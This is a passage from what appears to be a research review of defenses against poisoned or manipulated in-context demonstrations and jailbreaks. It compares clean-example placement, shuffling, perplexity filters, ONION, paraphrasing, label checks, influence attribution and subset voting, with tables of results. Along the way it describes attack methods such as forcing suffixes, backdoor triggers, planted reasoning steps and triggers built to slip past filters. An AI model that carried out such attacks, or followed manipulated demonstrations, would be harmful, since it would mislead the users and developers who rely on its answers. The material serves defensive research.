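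| Model | Ordinary reviews: 0% / 25% / 100% edited | Edited reviews, no demonstrations | Edited reviews: 0% / 25% / 100% edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.9 / 98.4 / 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 / 77.5 / 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 / 100 / 100 | 79.1 | 37.3 / 85.2 / 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 / 99.8 / 92.1 | 58.2 | 39.2 / 24.6 / 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 / 99.7 / 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 / 66.2 / 93.9 |
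| Gemma 4 31B | 100 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 / 100 / 99.9 |

Editing a quarter of the demonstrations lowered no model's score on ordinary reviews by more than 1.5 points, and it raised the scores of 13 of the 15 models on edited reviews. The exceptions were the two smallest models, Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma 4 2B, which did worse as more of the demonstrations were edited. Adding edited demonstrations as a defense could therefore weaken a small model.

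For many models, clean demonstrations had caused much of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 93.6 percent of edited reviews correctly with no demonstrations but only 62.6 percent with clean ones. Editing a quarter of the demonstrations recovered about half of that loss, so removing them all would have protected the model better.

These edits change the right answer, unlike DARD's typos. Qiu and colleagues came closer to DARD's case by adding irrelevant facts or numbers to demonstrations of logic and arithmetic problems without changing the answers. They tested these prompts only on ordinary problems, so the results show the loss in accuracy but not any protection. With a quarter of the demonstrations altered, accuracy on hard logic problems fell from 74.5 to 71.1 percent for Qwen2.5 14B, but only from 85.9 to 85.6 percent for Gemma 4 31B. On complex arithmetic, Llama 2 7B fell from 50.5 to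 46.8 percent with a quarter altered and to 28.2 percent with all of them altered, while the 13B and 70B versions lost no accuracy.

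## The order and position of demonstrations

A defender who adds examples to a prompt also has to decide where to put them. In tests, the same clean examples can stop most attacks in one position and hardly any in another. The theories behind ICLShield, In-Context Defense and SafeEnd don't account for this, because they multiply or add the effects of separate demonstrations, and a product or a sum is the same in any order.

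Nearly all current language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token i, the model computes a score Z_ij for every token j that it may draw on, and turns the scores into weights:

A_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ exp(Z_ik), summed over all k ≤ i

A larger A_ij means that token i takes more information from token j. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, explain that attention by itself ignores order, but position encodings and causal attention make order matter. Position encodings make the scores depend on the tokens' positions. Causal attention, the limit k ≤ i, lets the last demonstration draw on all the others but the first on none. Earlier research they cite proved that this limit alone lets a model reconstruct the order of its input.

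### How sensitive models are to order

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they reordered a set and 2.3 points when they replaced the examples. In GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. A developer could find a good order by testing up to 128 on about 250 labeled cases, but the best order for one set of math problems was only average on another.

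A search of this kind would not necessarily make a prompt safer. It rewards accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a well-made backdoor leaves intact.

Other studies found smaller effects in some settings. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation of the loss across orders was only about 11 percent of the average loss in text classification and linear regression. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that adding demonstrations makes order matter less in classification but more in reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations include worked steps.

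These averages understate what an attacker could do by reordering alone. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, tried every order of two to six sound demonstrations on Llama 3 8B and kept the worst one for each query. They counted an attack as successful if the answer's score was at most half its average over all orders. The attack succeeded on more than 50 percent of queries in one task and more than 80 percent in the other. Six demonstrations allow 720 orders, so chance alone would produce some bad results. But a trained network that proposed an order without trying them all did almost as well, which suggests that chance isn't the main reason the attack succeeds. Both methods found bad orders by using the correct answer, which a real attacker may not have.

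It is less clear which end of the prompt has more influence. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study of GPT-3 as evidence that models rely too much on early examples, while Mo and colleagues cite the same study for a bias towards late ones. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved an unchanged block of five demonstrations between four positions in ten open models. Accuracy was usually highest with the block at the start of the prompt, and placing it after the query changed the most answers. On arithmetic, though, the best position depended on the model. Moving the block from the start to after the query lowered the share of improved answers from 42 to 11 percent in Llama 3 3B but raised it from 21.5 to 88 percent in Llama 3 70B.

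### Clean examples before or after manipulated ones

The main test of position as a defense is in the May 2025 version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues. The defender draws a few clean examples at random from the same task and adds them to the prompt, without trying to find or remove the manipulated ones. If C̃ stands for the clean examples and C′ for the manipulated ones, the two possible prompts are:

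- clean first: I; C̃; C′; x
- clean last: I; C′; C̃; x

The query x comes last in both. The method needs a small pool of labeled examples but no access to weights or token probabilities. The paper gives two as a typical number of clean examples.

In the sentiment test, the attacker added suffixes to four demonstrations to force the answer "positive". The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that each model labeled correctly. Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2 are both sets of film reviews.

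| Model | Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defense | Clean first | Clean last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | SST-2 | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | Rotten Tomatoes | 93.1 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 18.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | SST-2 | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 | 17.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | Rotten Tomatoes | 80.5 | 6.7 | 70.4 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | SST-2 | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | Rotten Tomatoes | 92.1 | 2.4 | 74.7 | 18.8 |
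| Llama 3.1 8B | SST-2 | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rotten Tomatoes | 95.7 | 33.8 | 74.5 | 72.8 |

Placing the clean examples first worked better in seven of the eight cases, with an average accuracy of 64.5 percent compared with 28.1 percent for placing them last. In Vicuna, clean examples at the end had no effect. The advantage of placing them first comes entirely from the three older models. In Llama 3.1, the newest of the four, the two positions differed by only about 2 points, in opposite directions on the two datasets. A developer with a recent model therefore has little reason to expect a large gain from putting clean examples first.

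For harmful requests, the result was reversed. Here the manipulated demonstrations pair harmful requests with helpful answers, and the clean ones presumably pair similar requests with refusals. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Harmful demonstrations | No defense | Clean first | Clean last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 4, plain | 59.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2, with suffixes | 76.1 | 57.9 | 4.4 |
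| Vicuna 7B | 4, with suffixes | 97.2 | 86.0 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4, plain | 97.5 | 92.2 | 12.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 2, with suffixes | 90.5 | 28.0 | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4, with suffixes | 98.9 | 93.6 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4, plain | 1.5 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2, with suffixes | 28.6 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4, with suffixes | 62.0 | 66.4 | 9.3 |

Clean examples worked better at the end than at the start in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four attacks and two prompt lengths. Increasing the number of harmful demonstrations from two to four removed most of the effect of clean examples at the start but made little difference when they were at the end. On Mistral, the refusals did more than cancel the attack with suffixes, which succeeded less often against this defense than harmful requests sent alone, which the model answered 42.6 percent of the time.

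On Llama 3.1, the defense raised the success rates of three of the four attacks, which had hardly worked without it. Their success rates were 1.5 percent or less with no defense, between 2.1 and 4.8 percent with clean examples at the end of the prompt, and as high as 13.8 percent with clean examples at the start. Some of this increase may come from the measure, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. If the examples led the model to refuse in different words, those refusals would count as successful attacks.

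The same measure could also overstate how well the defense works. A model that copied the refusal from the last example, whatever the question, would get a perfect score. These tests include no harmless requests, so they can't rule this out.

### Why the best position may differ

Zhou and colleagues offer one explanation, which they support with a single example, a film review. LLaMA 7B's attention weights for that review were concentrated mainly on the first demonstrations, and when the clean examples came first, they got most of the attention. This fits the sentiment results, but by the same reasoning refusals should also work best at the start, and the opposite happened.

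A stronger influence from the last demonstrations would explain the results for refusals, but it would explain those for sentiment only if the model partly copies recent answers. Every refusal demonstration ends in the answer the defender wants, so copying any of them stops the attack. Clean film reviews carry both labels, so copying the last label gives the right answer only about half the time.

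Another possible reason is causal attention, which lets the model process each token using only the text up to that point. Clean examples therefore change the model's representation of the manipulated demonstrations only when placed before them. The attacker chose the suffixes by testing them in a prompt where the manipulated demonstrations directly followed the instruction, so putting clean examples in between might disrupt these finely tuned suffixes. Attacks that rely on plain harmful demonstrations have no such suffixes to disrupt. But this doesn't explain why position made so little difference to Llama 3.1's accuracy on film reviews.

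Nobody seems to have tested either of the last two explanations. Replacing the clean examples in front of the manipulated demonstrations with neutral text of the same length would show whether the examples help because of their content or only because they move the attacker's text. Repeating the sentiment test with only negative clean examples would show how much the models copy.

### The position of SafeEnd's refusal

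Chen and colleagues moved SafeEnd's single refusal demonstration to three positions in the prompt, using Llama 3.1 8B and a many-shot attack with 32 harmful examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Test | No refusal | Refusal at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, many-shot | 63.5 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| HarmBench, Crescendo | 77.0 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
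| AdvBench, many-shot | 74.8 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 4.5 |
| AdvBench, Crescendo | 86.2 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 0.0 |

Against the many-shot attack on HarmBench, the position of refusal demonstrations mattered far more than their number. One refusal at the start did almost as well as the ten used by In-Context Defense, but one at the end did much better than either.

"End" means something different in this test, however. SafeEnd puts the refusal after the attacker's final request, while Zhou and colleagues put their clean examples just before it. Chen and colleagues didn't test that position, so their results don't show whether the refusal has to follow the request or only has to come late. Zhou and colleagues found low success rates with clean examples before the request, which suggests that a late position may be enough. If so, a developer could put the refusal before the request, which leaves no doubt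 about which question the model should answer.

Chen and colleagues explain the result by saying that a refusal just before the answer better counteracts the harmful influence that has built up. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their formula, which simply adds the harmful and safe shifts. They also describe the model as updating itself token by token. Order could matter in that version, but they don't work out which position would be best.

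It is also surprising that SafeEnd harms performance so little, given that Cobbina and Zhou found that placing demonstrations after the query made answers unstable. The effect was especially strong in summarization, where nearly all outputs changed even in the largest models. Their prompts contained five ordinary demonstrations and no refusals, so the two results can both be right. It would still be sensible to test SafeEnd on summarization before using it there.

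### Shuffling

The simplest way to avoid a bad order is to shuffle the demonstrations. Mo and colleagues did this in their main tests of clean demonstrations as a defence for backdoored models, then compared it with grouping the examples by label. On Tweet Emotion, with five random examples per class, shuffling usually lowered attack success more than grouping did and hardly affected clean accuracy. They attribute this to the bias towards labels repeated near the end of the prompt.

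If the model favors the label it sees last, grouping demonstrations by label could also help the defender. When the last group has a label other than the attacker's target, the bias pushes the model away from that target. But the defender doesn't know the target, so shuffling is safer. In a poisoned template, the attacker may control the order as well as the examples, and could put the target label last.

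*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests a more drastic kind of shuffling against an attack in which some demonstrations contain a trigger and a planted reasoning step that leads to a wrong answer. One defense, Shuffle, leaves the demonstrations in place but mixes the reasoning steps within each. The other, Shuffle++, mixes all the words of those steps. Both aim to break the link between the planted step and the answer that follows it.

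The table shows attack success and clean accuracy for GPT-4, in percent. Xiang and colleagues measured clean accuracy by shuffling unattacked demonstrations.

| Task | Attack success: none / Shuffle / Shuffle++ | Clean accuracy: none / Shuffle / Shuffle++ |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 97.0 / 37.7 / 0.4 | 91.2 / 83.6 / 53.5 |
| Competition math (MATH) | 82.4 / 26.0 / 0.0 | 71.5 / 60.6 / 48.6 |
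| Arithmetic (ASDiv) | 95.6 / 37.8 / 0.8 | 91.4 / 84.5 / 55.4 |
| Everyday knowledge (CSQA) | 99.6 / 63.4 / 5.3 | 86.2 / 86.4 / 82.4 |
| True or false (StrategyQA) | 99.1 / 48.7 / 0.7 | 82.8 / 81.1 / 79.0 |
| Joining letters | 92.6 / 75.6 / 20.9 | 97.0 / 83.3 / 61.8 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that neither defense is effective. They are right about arithmetic, since Shuffle++ stopped nearly every attack on GSM8K but lowered accuracy by 38 points. On the two general-knowledge tasks, however, it reduced attack success to about 5 percent or less while lowering accuracy by about 4 points, a loss many developers would accept.

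A prompt with no demonstrations would have been a useful comparison. It removes the planted step, and GPT-4 might well solve more arithmetic problems without demonstrations than with ones whose reasoning is scrambled. If it did, Shuffle++ would have no advantage over deleting the demonstrations.

### Voting over reorderings

A defender can remove the effect of order by running the model on every possible order of the demonstrations and taking the most common answer. Rearranging the prompt doesn't change the result, because the model still runs on the same set of orders. Egressy and Stühmer tested this by reordering the answer options of multiple-choice questions. On science questions, a fine-tuned Gemma 2B got 55.2 percent right on average, but only 23.7 percent when they chose the worst order for each question. Taking the most common answer got 58.9 percent right, whatever the original order.

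Voting over every order of k demonstrations takes k! runs, which is 120 for five demonstrations and 40,320 for eight. Using only the k rotations, made by repeatedly moving the first demonstration to the end, reduces this to k runs, but the answer may then depend on the starting order. A random sample of orders can also reduce the number of runs, though two samples may give different answers.

Voting over reorderings doesn't remove the manipulated demonstrations, because each run contains all of them. Suppose there are two labels and the attack succeeds in a share q of all orders for a given query. With one random order, the attack succeeds with probability q. With a vote over all orders, it always fails if q is below one half and always succeeds if q is above it. With a vote over 11 randomly drawn orders and q = 0.6, it succeeds about 75 percent of the time. Voting over reorderings therefore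 helps against an attack that needs a particular order but strengthens one that works in most orders. Voting over separate subsets avoids this problem, because each manipulated demonstration appears in only one run.

Averaging over orders also gives up the benefit of good placement. If a defender ran the model on every possible order of the clean and attacker-supplied examples, few runs would have the clean ones in the best position. A defender who knows which examples are trustworthy may do better with one well-chosen order, if tests on the same task and model support it.

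### Models trained to ignore order

Recent research tries to make models less sensitive to order, which requires access to the weights. In PEARL, a second network learns to propose the most difficult order of the demonstrations for each training example. The language model trains on that order, and the two networks improve in turn. Chen, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others. With four demonstrations, PEARL raised the average score from 59.7 with ordinary fine-tuning to 63.1, and the score with the worst order for each query from 30.6 to 39.6. Shuffling the demonstrations during training raised the worst-order score only to 31.8 and lowered the average to 57.7.

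PEARL thus reduces the problem without solving it, since the worst order still costs the model more than a third of its average score.

Set-LLM instead changes the architecture. It gives all items in a set the same starting position and prevents the tokens of one item from drawing on those of another. Egressy and Stühmer prove that the order of the items then can't affect the output. On the science questions, the modified Gemma 2B scored 57.8 percent in every order with a single run, almost as high as the vote. Egressy and Stühmer tested only answer options. Demonstrations may be harder, because a model might need to compare them with each other to work out the task.

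Such changes may not always be necessary. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), a model with ordinary causal attention learned to solve logistic regression problems from examples in its prompt. Ten reorderings of the same 20 examples hardly changed its predictions, although its architecture does not guarantee this.

*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) points out that the order in which examples arrive would not affect a model's answer if the model first sorted them alphabetically. A developer can sort them with ordinary software before the prompt reaches the model, which takes almost no computation and no retraining. An attacker who writes some of the examples could still choose their first words so that sorting puts them in a favorable position.

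None of these methods makes a manipulated demonstration harmless. If a model ignored order completely, the defender would also lose any benefit from choosing where to place the clean examples.

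## Filtering and rewriting suspicious demonstrations

A defender can delete suspicious text or rewrite it to try to destroy whatever the attacker added, whereas adding clean examples leaves the attacker's text in the prompt. Most filters flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, because many early triggers were nonsense words. Others flag labels that look wrong, or demonstrations with an unusually large effect on the answer.

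### Perplexity

For a text of n tokens, w_1 to w_n, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)))

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a model gives the four words of "The jokes fell flat" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. Their product is 0.0005, so the perplexity is 0.0005^(−1/4) = 6.7, roughly as if the model had to choose among seven equally likely words each time.

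If an attacker inserts "qx" after "jokes", the model might give it a probability of 0.00001. The probability of "fell" might also drop to 0.02, because it now follows a nonsense word. The product is then 10^(−9), and the perplexity jumps to 63.1.

Perplexity depends on the average −ln p per token, so one odd word hardly changes it in a long text. Suppose ordinary tokens average 3 and an odd one has 9. Adding the odd token to a ten-token review raises the average to 3.5, but adding it to a 500-token prompt raises it only to 3.01. A defender therefore gets a clearer signal by checking each demonstration separately.

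### Deleting words, blocking texts and rewriting them

ONION, which Qi and colleagues published in 2021, checks one word at a time. For each word i, it computes

suspicion of word i = PPL(whole text) − PPL(text without word i)

and deletes every word that scores above a threshold. In the example, deleting "qx" lowers the perplexity from 63.1 to 6.7, so its score is 56.4. A small open model can do the scoring, so the defender doesn't need token probabilities from the model under protection.

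ONION suits triggers that are a single strange word. If the trigger is a fluent sentence, each word is predictable from the others, so deleting any one of them may make the text less predictable. A harmless but unusual name may get a high score.

A simpler filter computes the perplexity of a whole demonstration or prompt and blocks it if the value is too high. Paraphrasing uses a second model to rewrite the whole text, so the defender doesn't have to detect anything. Back-translation rewrites the text with a translation service instead, and Mo and colleagues used Google's to translate English into Chinese and back.

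### Results

Most results for these methods come from studies that used them as baselines for another defense. Mo and colleagues applied ONION and back-translation to queries for models with a backdoor in the weights. Ren and colleagues tested the same two methods against poisoned demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues tested ONION against suffixes that force one answer, and Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against jailbreaks. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, had GPT-4 paraphrase manipulated demonstrations. (They are not the team behind ICL-Evader.)

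The first five rows of the table give the change in attack success in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. The last two give recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that the defense restored.

| Method | Study | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Mo and colleagues | −13.0 | −91.5 to +19.1 |
| Back-translation | Mo and colleagues | −43.8 | −92.3 to −7.7 |
| ONION | Ren and colleagues | −3.5 | −48.3 to +15.5 |
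| Back-translation | Ren and colleagues | −3.1 | −51.3 to +11.5 |
| Perplexity filter | Chen and colleagues | −6.6 | −10.0 to −4.0 |
| ONION | Zhou and colleagues | 28% recovery | 0 to 78% |
| Paraphrasing | He and colleagues | 62% recovery | 36 to 90% |

Back-translation lowered attack success on backdoored models in all 12 tests by Mo and colleagues, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 3.7 points. In two tests it beat every version of their clean demonstrations. Against triggers based on sentence structure, it cut attack success from 100 to 33.8 percent on film reviews and to 7.7 percent on question classification. Translating a sentence into Chinese and back may well give it a more ordinary structure. Mo and colleagues write that such methods work less well against triggers based on style or sentence structure, because the syntax often survives, but these results don't support that for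 sentence structure.

A nonsense word can survive back-translation because a translator may copy it. On question classification, the rare-word trigger still worked 48.3 percent of the time after back-translation. The defense also failed against encoded instructions, which are long strings that a translator leaves unchanged.

In the same study, ONION helped mainly on two of the three rare-word tests. It cut attack success from 99.2 to 7.7 percent on question classification and from 99.1 to 40.7 percent on film reviews, but raised it from 30.6 to 42.8 percent on tweets. Mo and colleagues attribute such increases to the deletion of harmless words. These deletions also lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 9 points on film reviews and by 20 to 29 points on question classification. Questions are short, so deleting a word such as "who" may remove the best clue to the category.

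ONION and back-translation had small effects on average against poisoned demonstrations, but large effects in some cases. On news stories with GPT-Neo-1.3B, both roughly halved attack success, from 94.8 percent to 46.5 percent with ONION and 43.5 percent with back-translation. They did almost nothing against a planted reasoning step in arithmetic problems, which still appeared in more than 95 percent of LLaMA-3-8B's answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that ONION misses triggers made of several words, and that a model may still recognize a trigger after translation because its meaning survives.

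The gap between the two studies of back-translation, 43.8 points against 3.1, has at least two other possible causes. Some of the attacks on demonstrations were already weak, which left little to reduce. Also, if a defender translates both the demonstrations and the query, the trigger phrase may change in the same way in both, and the model could learn the link between the new phrase and the answer from the prompt. This can't happen with a backdoor in the weights, because the attacker fixed the trigger during training.

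Zhou and colleagues found that ONION restored 78 and 73 percent of Vicuna's lost accuracy on two sets of film reviews, but at most 14 percent of LLaMA 13B's and none of Llama 3.1's. They argue that perplexity filters would work poorly against their attack because it barely raises perplexity. But they measured perplexity over whole prompts, where a few suffix words have little effect on the average. The Vicuna results suggest that some of the suffixes stood out when ONION checked one word at a time.

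Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter in the SafeEnd study against four attacks, using two models and two sets of requests. In each of the 16 tests, it stopped 10 to 13 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For example, it lowered the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5 to 56.5 percent. Blocking a tenth of the attack prompts at random would have worked about as well. Harmful questions and answers can be fluent, so perplexity gives little reason to flag them. Scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than one point, so the filter wasn't blocking a tenth of all prompts, but Chen and colleagues reported no false-alarm rate for long, harmless conversations. The filter also added about 0.9 seconds per query.

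### Subtle edits to demonstrations

He et al. provide the most direct evidence on cleaning demonstrations. Their attack changed up to five words or characters in each demonstration, or added up to five tokens at the end, but did not change the labels. With five manipulated demonstrations, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 88.6 percent to between 18.5 and 26.8 percent.

They reported the average −ln p of the demonstrations as perplexity, without taking the exponential. For film reviews, it was 5.48 for clean examples, 6.66 with synonyms, 7.45 with changed characters and 7.75 with suffixes. They did not run a filter, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how well one would work, assuming that the reported spreads are standard deviations and the distributions are normal. A cutoff that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean examples would catch the following shares of manipulated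 ones.

| Data | Synonyms | Changed characters | Added suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16% | 54% | 63% |
| News stories | 60% | 94% | 97% |

The filter would work better on news because clean news stories are more predictable and vary less. But He and colleagues label the spreads as standard errors. If that label is right, individual examples vary much more than this estimate assumes, and the filter would catch far fewer attacks.

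Paraphrasing worked best against suffixes, restoring 83 to 90 percent of the lost accuracy across five datasets. It restored 52 to 68 percent after character changes and 36 to 48 percent after synonym replacement. When paraphrasing, GPT-4 can drop a string of irrelevant words or correct a misspelling, but a synonym looks like part of the message, so a faithful paraphrase preserves any change in meaning it caused.

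Even a recovery of 48 percent can leave a classifier useless. On film reviews with synonyms, paraphrasing raised accuracy from 18.5 to 52.1 percent, about the same as guessing. Paraphrasing clean demonstrations changed accuracy by between −5.5 and +2.4 points, so any loss was modest. The larger practical drawback may be the call to a second model, although a developer with a fixed template needs to rewrite its demonstrations only once.

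### Fluent text with the wrong label

Perplexity can't reveal a false label on an ordinary sentence:

> I left the cinema smiling and went back the next day. → negative

The attacker changes only the label, so the review's perplexity does not change. A paraphrase would keep both the review's positive meaning and its false label. He et al. tested this case by giving demonstrations random labels. On emotion classification, this lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 73.1 to 43.6 percent, and paraphrasing raised it only to 48.2 percent. On the other four datasets, paraphrasing changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +3.3 points.

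Scoring the label on its own works better than including it in the text, where one surprising word among many barely changes the average. The defender gives each demonstration's input to a trusted model, without the other demonstrations, and computes p(y_i | x_i), the probability of the label shown. If that label is "negative" and the model gives it a probability of only 0.02, the defender can remove the example or ask a person to review it.

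Published tests of such label checks on manipulated demonstrations are hard to find, but a model's accuracy on clean examples gives a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. In tests by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly labeled 98.4 percent of clean film reviews and 89.5 percent of clean news stories. A check that removed every example whose label differed from GPT-4o's would therefore discard about 2 percent of clean film reviews and 10 percent of clean news stories. With eight clean news demonstrations, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.895^8, or 59 percent. Losing one may do little harm, but the check would tend to remove ambiguous examples, which might teach a model the most.

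Label checks also do not stop attacks that keep the labels correct. These include the synonym and suffix attacks from He and colleagues and the main classification attack in the ICLShield tests. A fluent trigger in a correctly labeled example would pass both a perplexity filter and a label check.

### False alarms when screening passages

Better figures on false alarms come from research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up passages and gives them to the model with a question. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared filters for passages that an attacker had planted in the database. One filter, TrustRAG, groups similar passages and then has the language model judge which are malicious.

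Their own filter splits each passage into two parts and computes the average −ln p of each. It flags a passage if the difference between the two averages, or the higher of them, is unusual compared with 1,000 random passages from the database. It also flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. The table gives results, in percent, for one set of questions, where the attack planted five passages per question.

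| Filter | Clean passages flagged, no attack | Clean passages flagged, attack | Poisoned passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole passage | 19.7 | 69.7 | 40.7 |
| TrustRAG | 20.5 | 55.2 | 5.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The simple perplexity filter flagged most of the clean passages and still missed two fifths of the poisoned ones. Its false alarms also rose sharply under attack. A fixed cutoff should flag about the same share of clean text with or without an attack, so the cutoff or the mix of clean passages must have changed. TrustRAG caught nearly all the poisoned passages, but on two other datasets it flagged 33 and 47 percent of clean ones even without an attack.

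The combined filter was much more accurate, but it would need changes before a developer could use it on demonstrations. A short review has too few words to compare its two halves reliably. When a retriever chooses demonstrations because they resemble the query, as in the system that Yu and colleagues studied, the similarity rule would also flag exactly those demonstrations.

### Measuring influence

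A defender can also ignore how a demonstration reads and measure what it does to the answer. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one demonstration at a time. If S is the set of demonstrations, x the query and a the model's answer, then

influence of i = ln P(a | S, x) − ln P(a | S without i, x)

A large positive value means that the model would have been much less likely to give this answer without demonstration i.

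Leave-one-out can miss redundant poisoned demonstrations. Suppose a prompt contains two poisoned demonstrations, and either one is enough to make the model answer "positive". Removing either one leaves the other in place, so the answer stays the same and both get a score of zero.

Removing random groups of demonstrations can reveal a pair of poisoned ones when either is enough for the attack to succeed. If each demonstration has an even chance of staying in the prompt, the attack always succeeds when the first poisoned one is present. It succeeds half the time when the first is absent, because the second is still there half the time. This difference of 0.5 in success rate reveals the first one, and the second can be found the same way. But with m such demonstrations, the difference for each is only 1/2^(m−1), or about 0.06 when m is five.

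*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) is a method of this kind for tracing a model's statements to parts of its prompt. It deletes random groups of sentences, records how probable the original answer remains each time, and converts these probabilities to log odds. It then fits a linear model with one coefficient per sentence, setting most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed one run per sentence.

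The researchers used these scores to look for hidden instructions in documents that a model reads. In more than 95 percent of cases, the planted instruction was the most influential sentence. They proposed flagging the top-scoring sentences for a person to inspect, so that the system doesn't have to decide whether an influential sentence is harmful.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why that decision is hard. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the most influential sentences and asked the model to answer again, which improved its answers on two sets of questions. A high score was therefore a sign of useful text in this experiment, but a reason to distrust the text in the other. Similarly, the only negative demonstration in a film-review prompt could be very influential because it shows the model what a negative review looks like.

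### From influence to harm

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, tried to separate helpful from harmful influence in retrieved passages. Their filter generates one answer with all k passages and one with each passage removed, then computes

A_i = (1 − s_i) + λ × max(0, ΔH_i)

Here s_i is the similarity in meaning between the two answers. ΔH_i is the fall in the model's uncertainty when passage i is removed, and the researchers set λ to 0.5. The filter removes the passage with the highest score before the model gives its final answer. The idea is that removing either a useful or a poisoned passage changes the answer, but the model's uncertainty rises in the first case and falls in the second.

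Only the second term makes that distinction, and it can be too small to change which passage the filter removes. Suppose that removing the correct passage changes the answer a lot, with s = 0.3, and raises uncertainty, so that passage scores 0.7. If removing the poisoned passage gives s = 0.5 and ΔH = 0.6, it scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the filter removes the poisoned passage. But if the poisoned passage changes a date by only one year, the answers with and without it will look almost the same. With s = 0.9 and ΔH = 0.1, it scores 0.15, and the filter removes the correct passage instead.

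The filter reduced attack success to zero in every test that used it, but the attacks were weak, succeeding in at most 10.1 percent of cases without a defense. Each test also had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, so zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 9 percent in the smallest test and about 1.6 percent in the largest. When 30 percent of the data was poisoned, the share of questions with the correct passage among the top five fell from 31.8 to 27.4 percent for one retriever. Kumar and colleagues attribute this loss to false alarms, such as when the filter removes a passage because it alone contains a crucial fact.

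They also acknowledge that the filter can't detect several poisoned passages that agree with one another. They propose removing passages one at a time and measuring again after each removal, but have not reported results. If either of two poisoned passages can mislead the model on its own, the first round may score both near zero and remove a clean passage instead. The basic filter already needs six runs of the model for five passages.

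A passage often supplies a fact that no other passage contains, so removing it has a clear effect, but demonstrations of the same task overlap, and removing one might change the answer very little. Testing a prompt with 32 demonstrations would also take 33 runs, and the defender would have to repeat them for every query because a poisoned demonstration may matter only when the trigger is present.

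A defender with trusted, labeled queries could measure a demonstration's harm more directly by checking whether removing it makes the correct answers more probable. This could expose false labels or misleading edits, but not a well-made backdoor, which doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

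## Voting over separate subsets of demonstrations

Voting over separate subsets limits how much any single demonstration can affect the answer, however well the manipulated text blends in. Unlike a filter, it therefore doesn't have to decide which demonstrations are harmful.

For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the defender can also prove that a certain number of manipulated demonstrations can't change the answer. Voting over reorderings doesn't allow such a proof, because every run includes all the manipulated demonstrations.

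### The procedure and the proof

1. Assign each demonstration to one of k groups by a fixed rule. With groups of four, for example, demonstrations 1 to 4 form the first group and 5 to 8 the second.
2. Build k prompts, each containing the instruction, one group and the query.
3. Run the model once on each prompt, with random sampling switched off, and count the answers.
4. Return the label with the most votes and break ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

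Suppose an attacker alters T demonstrations but can't move them to other groups. Each one appears in a single prompt, so at least k − T prompts stay exactly the same and produce the same answers. At most T votes change. The worst change moves a vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The answer therefore stands if

lead > 2T

In the film-review task, 40 examples might form ten prompts of four examples each, with eight votes for "negative" and two for "positive", a lead of 6. Altering two examples can at worst narrow the vote to 6–4, so "negative" still wins. Altering three can force a 5–5 tie, which the tie-breaking rule then decides.

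The proof doesn't depend on how the model reacts to the altered prompts, so it also covers attackers who know the defense. A defender usually sees the votes only after a possible attack, but can use the same proof to infer what the original answer would have been. If a template gives a vote of 8 to 2 and an attacker has altered at most two of its examples, restoring them would change at most two votes, so the original template would have given the same answer.

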